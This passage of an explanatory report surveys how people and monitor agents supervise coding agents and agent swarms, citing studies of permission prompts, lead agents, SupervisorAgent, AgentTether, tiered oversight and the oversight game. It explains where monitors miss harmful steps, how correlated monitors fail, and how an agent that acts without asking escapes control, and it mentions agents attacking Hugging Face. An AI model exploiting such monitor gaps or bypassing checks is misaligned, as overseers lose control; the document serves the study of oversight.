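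The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant prompts do not lead to safe behaviour but notes that the check would still have let 11 per cent through. Even if ordinary users do several times better, they would miss many dangerous commands.

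Users respond differently when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan, which they reject 39 per cent of the time. They probably reject some plans because they want a different approach, not because they see danger. But plans come up less often than commands, and developers can judge them by what they want, which they know well. This suggests that a few questions about consequential choices use a developer's attention better than a hundred about individual commands.

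According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports an earlier Anthropic study, which found that people move away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience but interrupt the agent more often. According to an unsigned summary on the website jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, and the interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent.

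These users are moving from in the loop to on the loop. More interruptions may mean they have learned when to step in. But interruptions would increase somewhat anyway, because users who no longer approve every step can't stop the agent by refusing approval and have more need to interrupt it. The figures also leave out problems that nobody noticed, so they can't show whether experienced users supervise better.

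### Supervising several coding agents

Developers have begun to start other agents while one is working. One participant in the study by Park and colleagues planned the next task after giving an agent its instructions. Another did other work or watched YouTube. A third read the agent's output now and then and stopped the agent if something seemed badly wrong.

An agent's neglect time can be shorter than its running time. If an agent works for 45 minutes but misreads the task after 5, its neglect time was 5 minutes, and the developer may have to throw away the other 40 minutes of work. Developers in the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed tried to prevent this by putting more effort into the plan. They listed what the agent must not change, defined in advance what would count as finished, and had the agent ask about missing details. Some said that a good plan let them leave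 an agent alone for days, though these are individual accounts without a comparison group.

The developer still has to check the result. In an initial sample of 30 discussions, Park and colleagues marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring an agent as it ran. The counts suggest that developers find reviewing harder than monitoring, but they do not show how developers divide their time, because the discussions were selected for being rich in material on supervision.

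Review time limits fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes planning each task and then 15 minutes reviewing every hour of an agent's work. If the agent can work well for one hour, each task takes 25 minutes of her time, and her fan-out is 60 / 25 + 1 = 3.4. If better agents can work well for eight hours, each task takes 130 minutes, and her fan-out is 480 / 130 + 1 = 4.7. Her fan-out stays below 5 however long the agents can work, unless she reviews faster or less thoroughly.

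In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observed this pressure at a software company, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per engineer roughly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

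Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests, and the additional ones were larger, so the amount of code to read probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The company gave its developers unlimited access to commercial AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so He and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound and not as typical of the industry. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact effect of AI is uncertain.

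The rates at which developers reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat, so the study does not show that code quality suffered. The silent approvals may have been reasonable, either because the code was good or because automated review had already caught the obvious mistakes. But these rates count only problems that someone has found, and they do not measure whether reviewers still understand the code well enough to repair it when the agents cannot, which was Bainbridge's concern about operators. Some developers in the discussions that Park and colleagues studied guard against losing that understanding by still writing the difficult parts themselves. One periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

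## Lead agents and worker agents built on language models

A developer who supervises several coding agents soon runs out of time to plan their tasks and read their results, but she can give part of that work to a lead agent. The lead agent splits up her request, starts worker agents on the parts, and combines their results into one answer for her to read.

### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. Suppose the flood rescuers ask it which care homes in the district to evacuate first. The request would go through these steps:

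1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory. Its context window, the text a language model can take in at once, holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The system cuts off anything beyond that, which could include the plan.
2. It writes a task description for each worker, with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. One worker might look up the homes and their residents, another the closed roads and a third the flood forecast.
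3. It starts the workers, typically three to five at a time. Each has its own context window, so a long search through road reports does not fill up the lead agent's.
4. Each worker searches, judges what it finds, adjusts its next query and finally sends back its findings in condensed form.
5. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If it still lacks the number of residents at one home, it can start another worker or change the plan.
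6. A separate citation agent links the claims in the report to passages in the sources, and the rescuers receive the answer.

Much depends on how the lead agent delegates work. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Early lead agents also started 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic's engineers then added rules to the lead agent's instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and possibly more than ten for complex research.

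In mid-2025, people still designed most of the agents' organisation, but a year later users could leave more of it to the model. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, describes in his newsletter One Useful Thing how he asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to think up ideas for his next post and pick one. He used GPT-6 Astra in a mode that allows it to delegate, and Codex started three agents. When he described three teams (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers) in a few sentences, Codex started thirteen agents.

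### Choices in designing a hierarchy

Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, sorts such designs along five axes. The taxonomy covers power grids and robot teams as well as language models, and it is a tool for comparing designs, without tests of which works best. Applied to Anthropic's system, it looks like this:

| Axis | Range of choices | Anthropic's research system in 2025 |
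|---|---|---|
| Control | One agent decides, no agent leads, or several layers share control | One lead agent above one layer of workers |
| Information flow | Down, up or sideways | Tasks go down and findings come up |
| Roles and tasks | Set in advance, or settled during the run | Lead, worker and citation roles are set; the lead agent chooses each worker's topic |
| Time | All agents decide at the same pace, or upper layers plan further ahead | The lead agent decides between batches of work, the workers after each search |
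| Communication links | Fixed or changing | Each worker exchanges messages only with the lead agent |

In this scheme, depth (the number of layers) is classified under control, and the timing of task assignment is classified partly under roles and partly under time. In the contract net protocol of 1980, for example, a manager auctions each task, so no agent is assigned the task until the bids are in. Anthropic's lead agent assigned a batch of tasks at once and waited for all of them to finish.

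Moore argues that fixed roles make a system easier to verify and explain, because everyone knows which agent is responsible for what. Roles that change let the system adapt when an agent fails or the work shifts, but they can make its behaviour unpredictable to the people overseeing it.

A lead agent built on a language model can create a worker to suit the job, whereas a drone controller usually has to distribute work among the drones on hand. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models lead, defines an agent swarm partly as a system in which the lead agent creates workers during the run and gives each its own role, model and tools. A person who submits a request to such a system may therefore not know how many agents will act on it.

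### When a lead agent helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The baseline was a single agent, and the other four were teams. In the simplest team, workers attempted the task independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent directed the workers and checked their results. In the third, the workers debated one another without a leader. The fourth had a lead agent but also allowed some messages between workers. All five had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

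The average success rates, in per cent, show how much the task matters:

| Task | Single agent | Lead agent and workers | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Common office tasks | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Fixing reported software faults | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

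Financial analysis divides easily. One worker can study news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effect on its operations, and the lead agent combines their findings. In the video game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The lead agent gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting was necessary. The messages between them used up budget that the single agent spent on the task.

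The rescuers' request contains both kinds of work. Several workers can look up care homes, roads and forecasts at the same time. But if there is only one bus, each trip depends on where the last one ended, so a single agent would probably plan the route better.

Across all six sets of tasks, the lead-and-worker teams succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time and the single agents 46.6 per cent, although the teams took almost four times as many turns. By contrast, on Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent.

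The difference in token budgets probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In its analysis of a web-browsing test, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. When Kim and colleagues gave both setups the same budget on a related browsing test, adding a lead agent and workers made almost no difference. A team is thus partly a way to use more tokens on a question than fit in one context window.

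Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The evidence is mixed. The statistical term that tests the rule directly was no longer significant when the analysis accounted for all 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks. There are also exceptions in both directions. Debating workers did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and adding a lead agent made results worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time.

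Anthropic put the stronger model in charge. In the browsing test of Kim and colleagues, however, strong workers under a weak lead agent did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. Still, a lead agent seems to need some minimum level of ability. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a trial in which the lead agent only chose which earlier solution each worker should build on. The worker model, MiniMax-M2.5, struggled even with this reduced job, so the researchers gave the job to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate comparison with a budget of 50 dollars per task, the full system beat a rival multi-agent system on 10 of 15 optimisation tasks and equalled it on two.

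### How far errors multiply

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a lead agent only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work arose when coordination failed, based on an analysis of the tokens in the records of each run. They cannot mean that a team gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agents already failed at 53.4 per cent of the tasks.

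For wrong answers, the relevant number is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

- Independent workers: 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18
- Lead agent and workers: 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01

Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure. The larger figures also did not help predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

A lead agent still did better than no coordination on five of the six sets of tasks, partly because it compared the workers' answers. Independent workers left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1 per cent, against 8.3 per cent with a lead agent. But the rate was only 11.2 per cent when workers debated one another, so agents can catch many of one another's omissions without a leader. Checking helped most in financial analysis, where the answers were numbers that another agent could verify.

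More agents also mean more messages. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their results in which the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, while a single agent took 7.2. On a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has little left for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best team size for building web applications at about eight, where each agent uses the fewest tokens. However, that measure favours agents that use few tokens and does not show which team builds the best application.

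### Swarms that organise themselves

These results imply that a swarm of a thousand agents would spend nearly all its effort on coordination. But the experiments used models from 2025 in structures that people had designed, and AI companies have since begun to train models to work in groups.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in interviews that the company had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. According to a summary of his remarks in the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains its models partly in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. The agents then form their own structures to suit the task. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train" and did not explain how OpenAI solved the problem.

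*Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, traces the idea for the swarm to an employee who wanted daily information about stocks. She had written a hundred lines of rules about what the company's Kimi model should look up and when before she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand. The company decided to have the model learn when to split the work and how to delegate it.

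Lead agents can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained lead agent. Zhang divides the lead agent's job into five decisions: when to start a worker, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Rewarding these decisions is difficult. If a team of ten succeeds and every member gets the same reward, training also strengthens the habits of a member that contributed nothing. It is also hard to tell from one success whether all ten members were needed.

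As of May 2026, Zhang had found no published method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. This gap matters in practice, since Anthropic saw its early agents keep searching when they already had enough information.

Mollick had expected people to design these organisations carefully, as they would a company, and to need years to learn how. In One Useful Thing he now calls that expectation a fairly large mistake. He argues that much of management deals with employees having their own goals, keeping information to themselves and finding communication an effort, and that agents have far fewer of these problems.

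Mollick's main example is the swarm that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026. The agents exchanged ideas within their groups without anyone telling them how. But people had set up several groups to work on different problems and later moved the effort to Navier–Stokes. Codex carried the best ideas from group to group. Mollick's own thirteen agents appeared only after he had sketched three teams. So people have stopped assigning individual tasks, but they still choose the goal and sometimes outline the organisation.

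Self-organisation can also go badly. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports an informal test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation. The agents dropped many of their first projects after zombies attacked, and they became increasingly bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. This was one test in a game, and progress is easier to see in a proof than in a civilisation. Even so, it suggests that capable models do not organise themselves well on every task.

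In another game, a team of OpenAI's agents that acted like a hive won six of seven matches against a team of Claude agents with a single leader. These matches do not show which structure is better, because the teams also ran on different models.

Large companies may not remain the only ones to do this kind of training. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives a worked example of training small models to communicate in a swarm for about 50 dollars.

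### What thousands of agents add

The reported number of agents per system has risen quickly. Anthropic's 2025 research system used more than ten workers for its hardest questions. Kimi's swarm could run 100 in January 2026 and 300 in April, though Zhang treats these counts as the company's own reports, not as independently reproduced results. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* also claims that the swarm is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The Navier–Stokes swarm had 10,000 agents, which used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

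According to Understanding AI, Brown thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. He gave less than a tenth of the credit to the multi-agent method and the rest to the strength of the model. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that a group of agents can do more thinking at the same time when a single agent would take too long. The group is less efficient, because no agent has the whole context. He also said that there is little good science on swarms of this size.

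Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this view. Most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated the loss with a model that economists use for human teams. In its usual form, n agents work n^λ times as fast as one, where λ (lambda) would be 1 if they never got in each other's way. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A hundred agents would then work 10 to 25 times as fast as one and expend 4 to 10 times as much total effort to reach the same result.

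Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found some evidence that a swarm can do more than deliver sooner what one agent would eventually deliver. On certain tests, their teams of agents scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and one task was finished only by a team. Understanding AI regards the question as open because the result rests on a few examples.

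### The lead agent as the only checker

A person who works through a lead agent appears to supervise one agent even when 300 are at work. The other agents' work still has to be checked, and in many systems only the lead agent checks it. The definition in *SwarmBench* has a single agent plan the work, create the workers, coordinate them and synthesize the final result. In Anthropic's system, the same lead agent wrote the tasks, judged the findings and decided when they were sufficient. The citation agent matched claims to sources but did not help decide whether the workers had looked for the right things.

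If the lead agent takes "care homes" to mean only homes for the elderly, its workers will leave out a children's home by the river, even though every report matches its task description. Rescuers who know the district might notice the omission, but they asked the system because they did not have a list of care homes.

Anthropic's early agents consistently preferred websites written to rank high in search results over more reliable sources such as academic papers, and this fault passed through every level of the system. Anthropic credits human testers with noticing it and cites it as the kind of problem that automated tests miss. The developers then added advice on judging sources to the agents' instructions.

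The lead agent in that system also waited until a batch of workers had finished before checking their results, so it could not intervene in their individual actions. A mistaken search wastes only time and tokens. But if the workers could delete files or send messages to the care homes, the damage would be done before the lead agent read a report. Letting it follow workers as they run would help, but Anthropic expected that to make results harder to coordinate and errors harder to contain.

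The size of the lead agent's context window also limits how many workers it can supervise. If each worker returns a 2,000-token report, 100 reports fill a 200,000-token window. A lead agent with 300 workers has to request shorter reports, read them in stages or add a layer of agents between itself and the workers, so it gets less detail about what each worker did.

A swarm that organises itself may have no agent that reads everything. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* calls such swarms multi-leader. It includes among them the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, where leaders emerged according to what they had found out and shared. The Navier–Stokes agents sent about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or 8.5 a second, far more than any person could follow. Mathematicians can check a finished proof without reading the messages behind it, but agents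 that act on other people's systems have to be watched while they work, because a check at the end comes too late. Developers have therefore turned to monitor agents.

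## Agents on the loop: software that supervises other agents

An agent on the loop is a software agent that monitors other agents while they work and can stop or correct them, as a human on the loop can. It can read a swarm's messages far faster than a person can.

The phrase "agent on the loop" has no settled definition, and the related labels are no clearer. A "supervisor agent" may assign work, check it, or both. "Guardian agent" suggests checking, but does not specify whether the agent can block an action or only report it. By analogy with the human terms, an "agent in the loop" should be one that must approve an action before it happens.

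Suppose the flood rescuers let their research agents email evacuation notices to care homes. A monitor that can cancel each email during a one-minute delay before it is sent is on the loop. A monitor that reads the emails only after they are sent cannot stop them, but it may still prevent the next mistake.

### Choosing which steps to review

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, a monitor that developers can add to an existing team of language-model agents. It monitors the points where an agent exchanges information with another agent, a tool or a memory, because errors spread from there. For example, if an agent misreads a web page and saves the mistake in a shared memory, every agent that later consults the memory may repeat it.

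Having a language model review every step would cost too much, so a simple program without one first selects the steps to review. For GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, other tools and several steps of reasoning, the program checks these conditions in order:

1. A worker has delivered its final report.
2. The step produced an error.
3. The agent has reached another multiple of eight steps, or has made the same tool call five times in a row.
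4. A tool has returned more than 3,000 characters.

If none of these applies, the step passes without review.

For each selected step, SupervisorAgent receives the agent's name, the overall task, the agent's own part of it, its recent actions and a summary of the latest step. If the program selected the step because of possible inefficiency, SupervisorAgent also receives a record of what all the agents have done. It has four possible actions:

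- Approve: the agent carries on.
- Give guidance: SupervisorAgent adds a hint to the tool's result.
- Correct the observation: it replaces the tool's result with a corrected or shorter version.
- Run a verification: it sends a question to a separate agent with its own tools and adds the findings to the result.

SupervisorAgent's options depend on what triggered the review. After an error, it cannot simply approve. If an agent may be working inefficiently, the supervisor can approve or give guidance, since a repetitive search is sometimes the quickest way to finish. If a result is too long, it can only shorten the text. It can give guidance at most twice per sub-task, so it cannot keep correcting an agent that does not respond.

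One GAIA question shows a photograph of dogs in harnesses and asks which meat is mentioned in a story on the harness maker's website. An agent was paging through the company's 82-page blog when SupervisorAgent told it to search for the story by date instead. The agent found the story, and the answer was bacon. Without SupervisorAgent, the team of agents used three search agents in turn and gave up. The hint explains only part of this difference, because those three agents had searched for the wrong company, while the supervised agent was already on the right website when it received the hint.

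SupervisorAgent reviews a step after it has run, so it can keep an error from spreading to later steps but cannot prevent the step itself. A later review is usually good enough for a web search, but it is too late to stop an email from going to the wrong care home.

### What SupervisorAgent saves

Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, a framework for building agent teams, and compared the two versions on GAIA using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

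| GAIA tasks | Accuracy without SupervisorAgent | Accuracy with SupervisorAgent | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.91% | 50.91% | 29.68% |
| Level 1 (easiest) | 62.26% | 62.26% | 13.48% |
| Level 2 | 53.49% | 51.16% | 34.64% |
| Level 3 (hardest) | 19.23% | 26.92% | 29.23% |

The savings are net of SupervisorAgent's own tokens, which made up about 15 per cent of the supervised team's total. Tasks took longer, averaging 321 seconds instead of 234. Accuracy fell on the middle difficulty level and rose on the hardest, but each change amounts to only about two tasks and could easily be chance.

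Most of the saving came from shortening long results. When Lin and colleagues switched that off, the saving fell to 16 per cent. Shortening can also do harm, because an agent may need details that look like clutter, such as a notice that a page continues, to decide what to do next.

Whether a monitor saves tokens depends on the agents it supervises. AWorld, another framework, has its own monitor, the Guard agent, which verifies facts at key steps. On 30 GAIA tasks chosen for their high token use, AWorld solved 23 per cent without a monitor, 30 per cent with its Guard agent and 37 per cent with SupervisorAgent. With SupervisorAgent, it used 37 per cent fewer tokens than with the Guard agent but 45 per cent more than without a monitor. SupervisorAgent halved Smolagent's token use on the same tasks, but Smolagent had been using more than nine times as many tokens as AWorld.

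Lin and colleagues tested SupervisorAgent on six benchmarks covering general questions, mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, none of which tests whether it can stop harmful behaviour. The program that selects steps for review looks for signs of waste and error, which a harmful step may not show. For example, if a worker emails residents' medical records to the wrong address, the step may be short and run without an error message, so it could easily pass without review.

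### Making a correction last

A monitor may identify a mistake correctly and still fail to change what the agent does. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *AgentTether*, using agents that handle simulated customer requests for a shop, an airline and a bank. In one banking task, an agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing an account. It left the amount out of the deposit command, so the deposit failed and the agent could not close the account. When the agent tried to diagnose the failure itself, it blamed the account information and repeated the incomplete command.

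The cause of a failure often lies well before its first visible sign. In the median failed banking run, the first wrong or missing action came four required steps before the end. AgentTether, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, looks for the cause as follows:

1. It divides the record of a failed run into steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the result.
2. It links steps that follow one another or share data, such as an account number, so that it can trace an error back to its source.
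3. Two programs look for unusual steps. One learned what normal work looks like from about 21,000 successful runs on other tasks, while the other compares the steps within the failed run.
4. A language model reads the suspicious steps, names the likely cause and writes guidance for a new attempt.
5. During the new attempt, a monitor compares the agent's actions with the guidance. If the agent repeats itself or departs from the guidance, the monitor usually adds a reminder to the next tool result.

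The reminders are needed because agents follow guidance less as they work. In an experiment without reminders, 99 per cent of new attempts followed the guidance at first, but 71 per cent still did by the fifth tool call, and about half by the thirteenth.

Of 261 tasks, the agents failed 123 on the first run. Zhao and colleagues then allowed up to three new attempts:

| Help given between attempts | Failed tasks repaired, out of 123 |
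|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| A report of how the last attempt ended | 48 |
| The agent's own reflections | 55 |
| AgentTether's guidance | 74 |
| AgentTether's guidance and reminders | 85 |

Reminders can also hinder an agent. Of the banking tasks, 13 succeeded only with reminders and 3 succeeded only without them. The monitor intervened about 11 times per task in the 13 it helped and about 29 times per task in the 3 it harmed. Repeated warnings around a necessary action may lead an agent to keep revising its plan instead of carrying the action out.

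The experiment included only tasks that had already failed, so it does not show how often AgentTether would disrupt an agent that was about to succeed. The benchmark also identifies the failed runs and lets the agent start again. A real bank may not notice a failure for weeks, and it cannot always reverse a payment. AgentTether has so far monitored only single agents, and Zhao and colleagues leave teams to future work.

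### Passing a case to a higher level

A monitor can escalate by passing the decision to a supervisor with more authority or ability, instead of giving the same agent another attempt. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system for safety questions in medicine with three levels modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. The agents at all three levels are general-purpose language models instructed to play these roles.

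One agent chooses the kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to levels. Each agent that reviews the case rates the risk from low to critical, states its confidence, gives its reasons and recommends for or against escalation. A single recommendation to escalate is enough to propose escalation, but the level above can reject the proposal and return the case with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the answer. These agents are strictly in the loop rather than on it, because the answer has to wait for their review.

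The system can also request a human review. It often does so when its agents are highly confident, usually because they have concluded that the risk is high or critical. A system that escalated only when its agents were unsure would not send these cases to a doctor.

Kim and colleagues report that their system outperformed the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62 per cent on decisions about which patients to treat first, against 57 per cent for the next best method. Other margins were smaller than the variation between runs. In a supplementary study, feedback from clinicians raised accuracy on such decisions from 40 to 60 per cent.

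The lowest level seems to matter most. Safety fell furthest when Kim and colleagues removed its agents, though partly because they removed three agents from that level and only one from the highest. In a second experiment, putting the strongest models at the bottom and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest models throughout, while the reverse order was less safe. This makes sense because a specialist at the top cannot help with a case that no agent below recognises as dangerous.

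### False alarms and missed harm

These three studies do not show how well a monitor would find a few harmful actions among a great many harmless ones. Even an accurate monitor struggles with this. Suppose a swarm takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful actions, about the same share as Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code blocked in its test, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones:

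- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms point to real harm. A person who spends two minutes on each alarm needs 336 hours to examine them all, and is likely to stop paying close attention long before the end. If the monitor instead blocks everything it flags, it stops 111 harmless actions for every harmful one.

Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent does little to solve this problem, because it adds only nine true alarms. But cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent leaves about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms are real.

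A designer can also add a second monitor, with the same error rates, that reviews only the first monitor's alarms. If the two err independently, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. But the pair misses 19 harmful actions instead of 10, because either monitor can let one through.

The second monitor can instead review the actions that the first one passed. A harmful action then gets through only if both monitors miss it:

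share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

If the monitors' errors are independent, 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, of harmful actions get past both. But if the second monitor misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, 0.10 × 0.80, or 8 per cent, get through. In either case, the second monitor can add up to about 9,900 false alarms.

The second monitor could still detect 90 per cent of harmful actions when tested alone. It would miss eight of the ten that the first monitor missed and two of the ninety that the first one caught. Testing each monitor separately does not show how much protection they provide together, so the designer has to test the second one on the cases the first one missed.

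### Teaching an agent when to ask

A designer can also train an agent to ask for a check when an action is risky. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game between an AI agent and a human. At each step, an existing program proposes an action. The agent chooses either to "play", meaning to go ahead alone, or to "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it:

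| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down |

The human has no power over an agent that plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to find out what would give an agent a reason to ask when nothing forces it to.

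They prove a guarantee about a single change, in which the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and everything else stays the same. If the switch does not make the agent worse off, it does not make the human worse off either. The proof measures how well off each party is by its value, meaning the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The guarantee has two conditions:

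- The game has a potential, a shared quantity Φ. Whenever one party alone changes its behaviour, its own value changes by exactly as much as Φ.
- Asking is a burden. The human's value is Φ plus a remainder U, which depends on the agent's behaviour, and U must not fall when the agent stops asking. A consultant who earned a fee for every question could violate this condition.

The result follows in two lines:

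change in the agent's value = change in Φ ≥ 0

change in the human's value = change in Φ + change in U ≥ 0.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The guarantee is then almost trivial, because whatever is good for the agent is by definition good for the human. The hard part becomes writing a reward that includes everything the human cares about.

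In one of their experiments, Overman and Bayati used a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. If a check always prevents the unsafe action, and delays and later steps don't matter, a check is worthwhile when

probability of an unsafe action × 50 > 0.1 + 0.1,

which means a probability above 0.4 per cent. With a penalty of 5, the threshold would be 4 per cent. The designer's choice of penalty therefore largely determines how cautious the agent becomes.

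Overman and Bayati also prove weaker results for parties whose interests differ slightly. Suppose each party's reward can differ from a shared reward by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ / (1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, almost as much as the penalty for one unsafe action. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee gives little protection in a long task unless the two rewards match very closely.

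In their first experiment, a program learned to cross a grid, and the researchers then added lava to its usual route. The simulated human could recognise lava but otherwise moved at random. The two players still learned to avoid the lava completely, with checks on about 28 per cent of steps.

The second experiment used language models for both players, so it in effect tested one agent supervising another. The tasks involved tools such as email, payments and smart locks, and the instructions left out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to give guests access to a house without saying for how long. After training, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the supervisor's choices closely matched the agent's.

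But the researchers had decided in advance which situations were risky, and a check in those situations always led to a safe next step. The experiment shows that two models can learn when to involve each other, but not that the supervisor would recognise a bad action or that a human supervisor would learn to respond the same way.

### Supervising a stronger agent

The simulated human on the grid was less capable than the agent, but it could still help because it recognised lava. A supervisor that cannot recognise the danger has a harder task. Overman and Bayati cite Kenton and colleagues (2024), who found that weaker language models can judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability is too large.

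Nested oversight, which Engels and colleagues studied in 2025, tries to control a much stronger agent through a chain of supervisors. A trusted agent supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger agent becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one, and so on. The steps are kept small because each is more likely to succeed when supervisor and subordinate are closer in strength, but every added step is another opportunity to fail.

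For example, suppose that direct supervision across the whole gap succeeds half the time, and that an intermediate supervisor divides the gap in two. If supervision across each half succeeds 80 per cent of the time, both steps succeed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, which is better than direct supervision. If each step succeeds only 65 per cent of the time, both succeed 42 per cent of the time, which is worse. Even if each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time.

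This calculation treats each step as either a complete success or a complete failure. In practice, a failure low in the chain may go unnoticed, and the chain's builders may then trust a supervisor they should not.

### Who watches the monitor

If agents need a monitor because they make mistakes, an agent that monitors them needs one for the same reason, and adding another agent above it repeats the problem. In discussing Tiered Agentic Oversight, Kim and colleagues suggest a "meta-oversight layer" to catch failures within the hierarchy, but that layer could also fail.

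The chain of supervisors can end in ordinary code rather than another language model, as with SupervisorAgent's limit of two hints per sub-task. AgentTether's rules similarly require evidence for each intervention, space interventions out, and halt most of them once the agent has made the expected corrections. A rule-based supervisor could also restrict which actions a monitor can take. These limits reduce the damage from a bad monitor, but they don't help it detect more problems.

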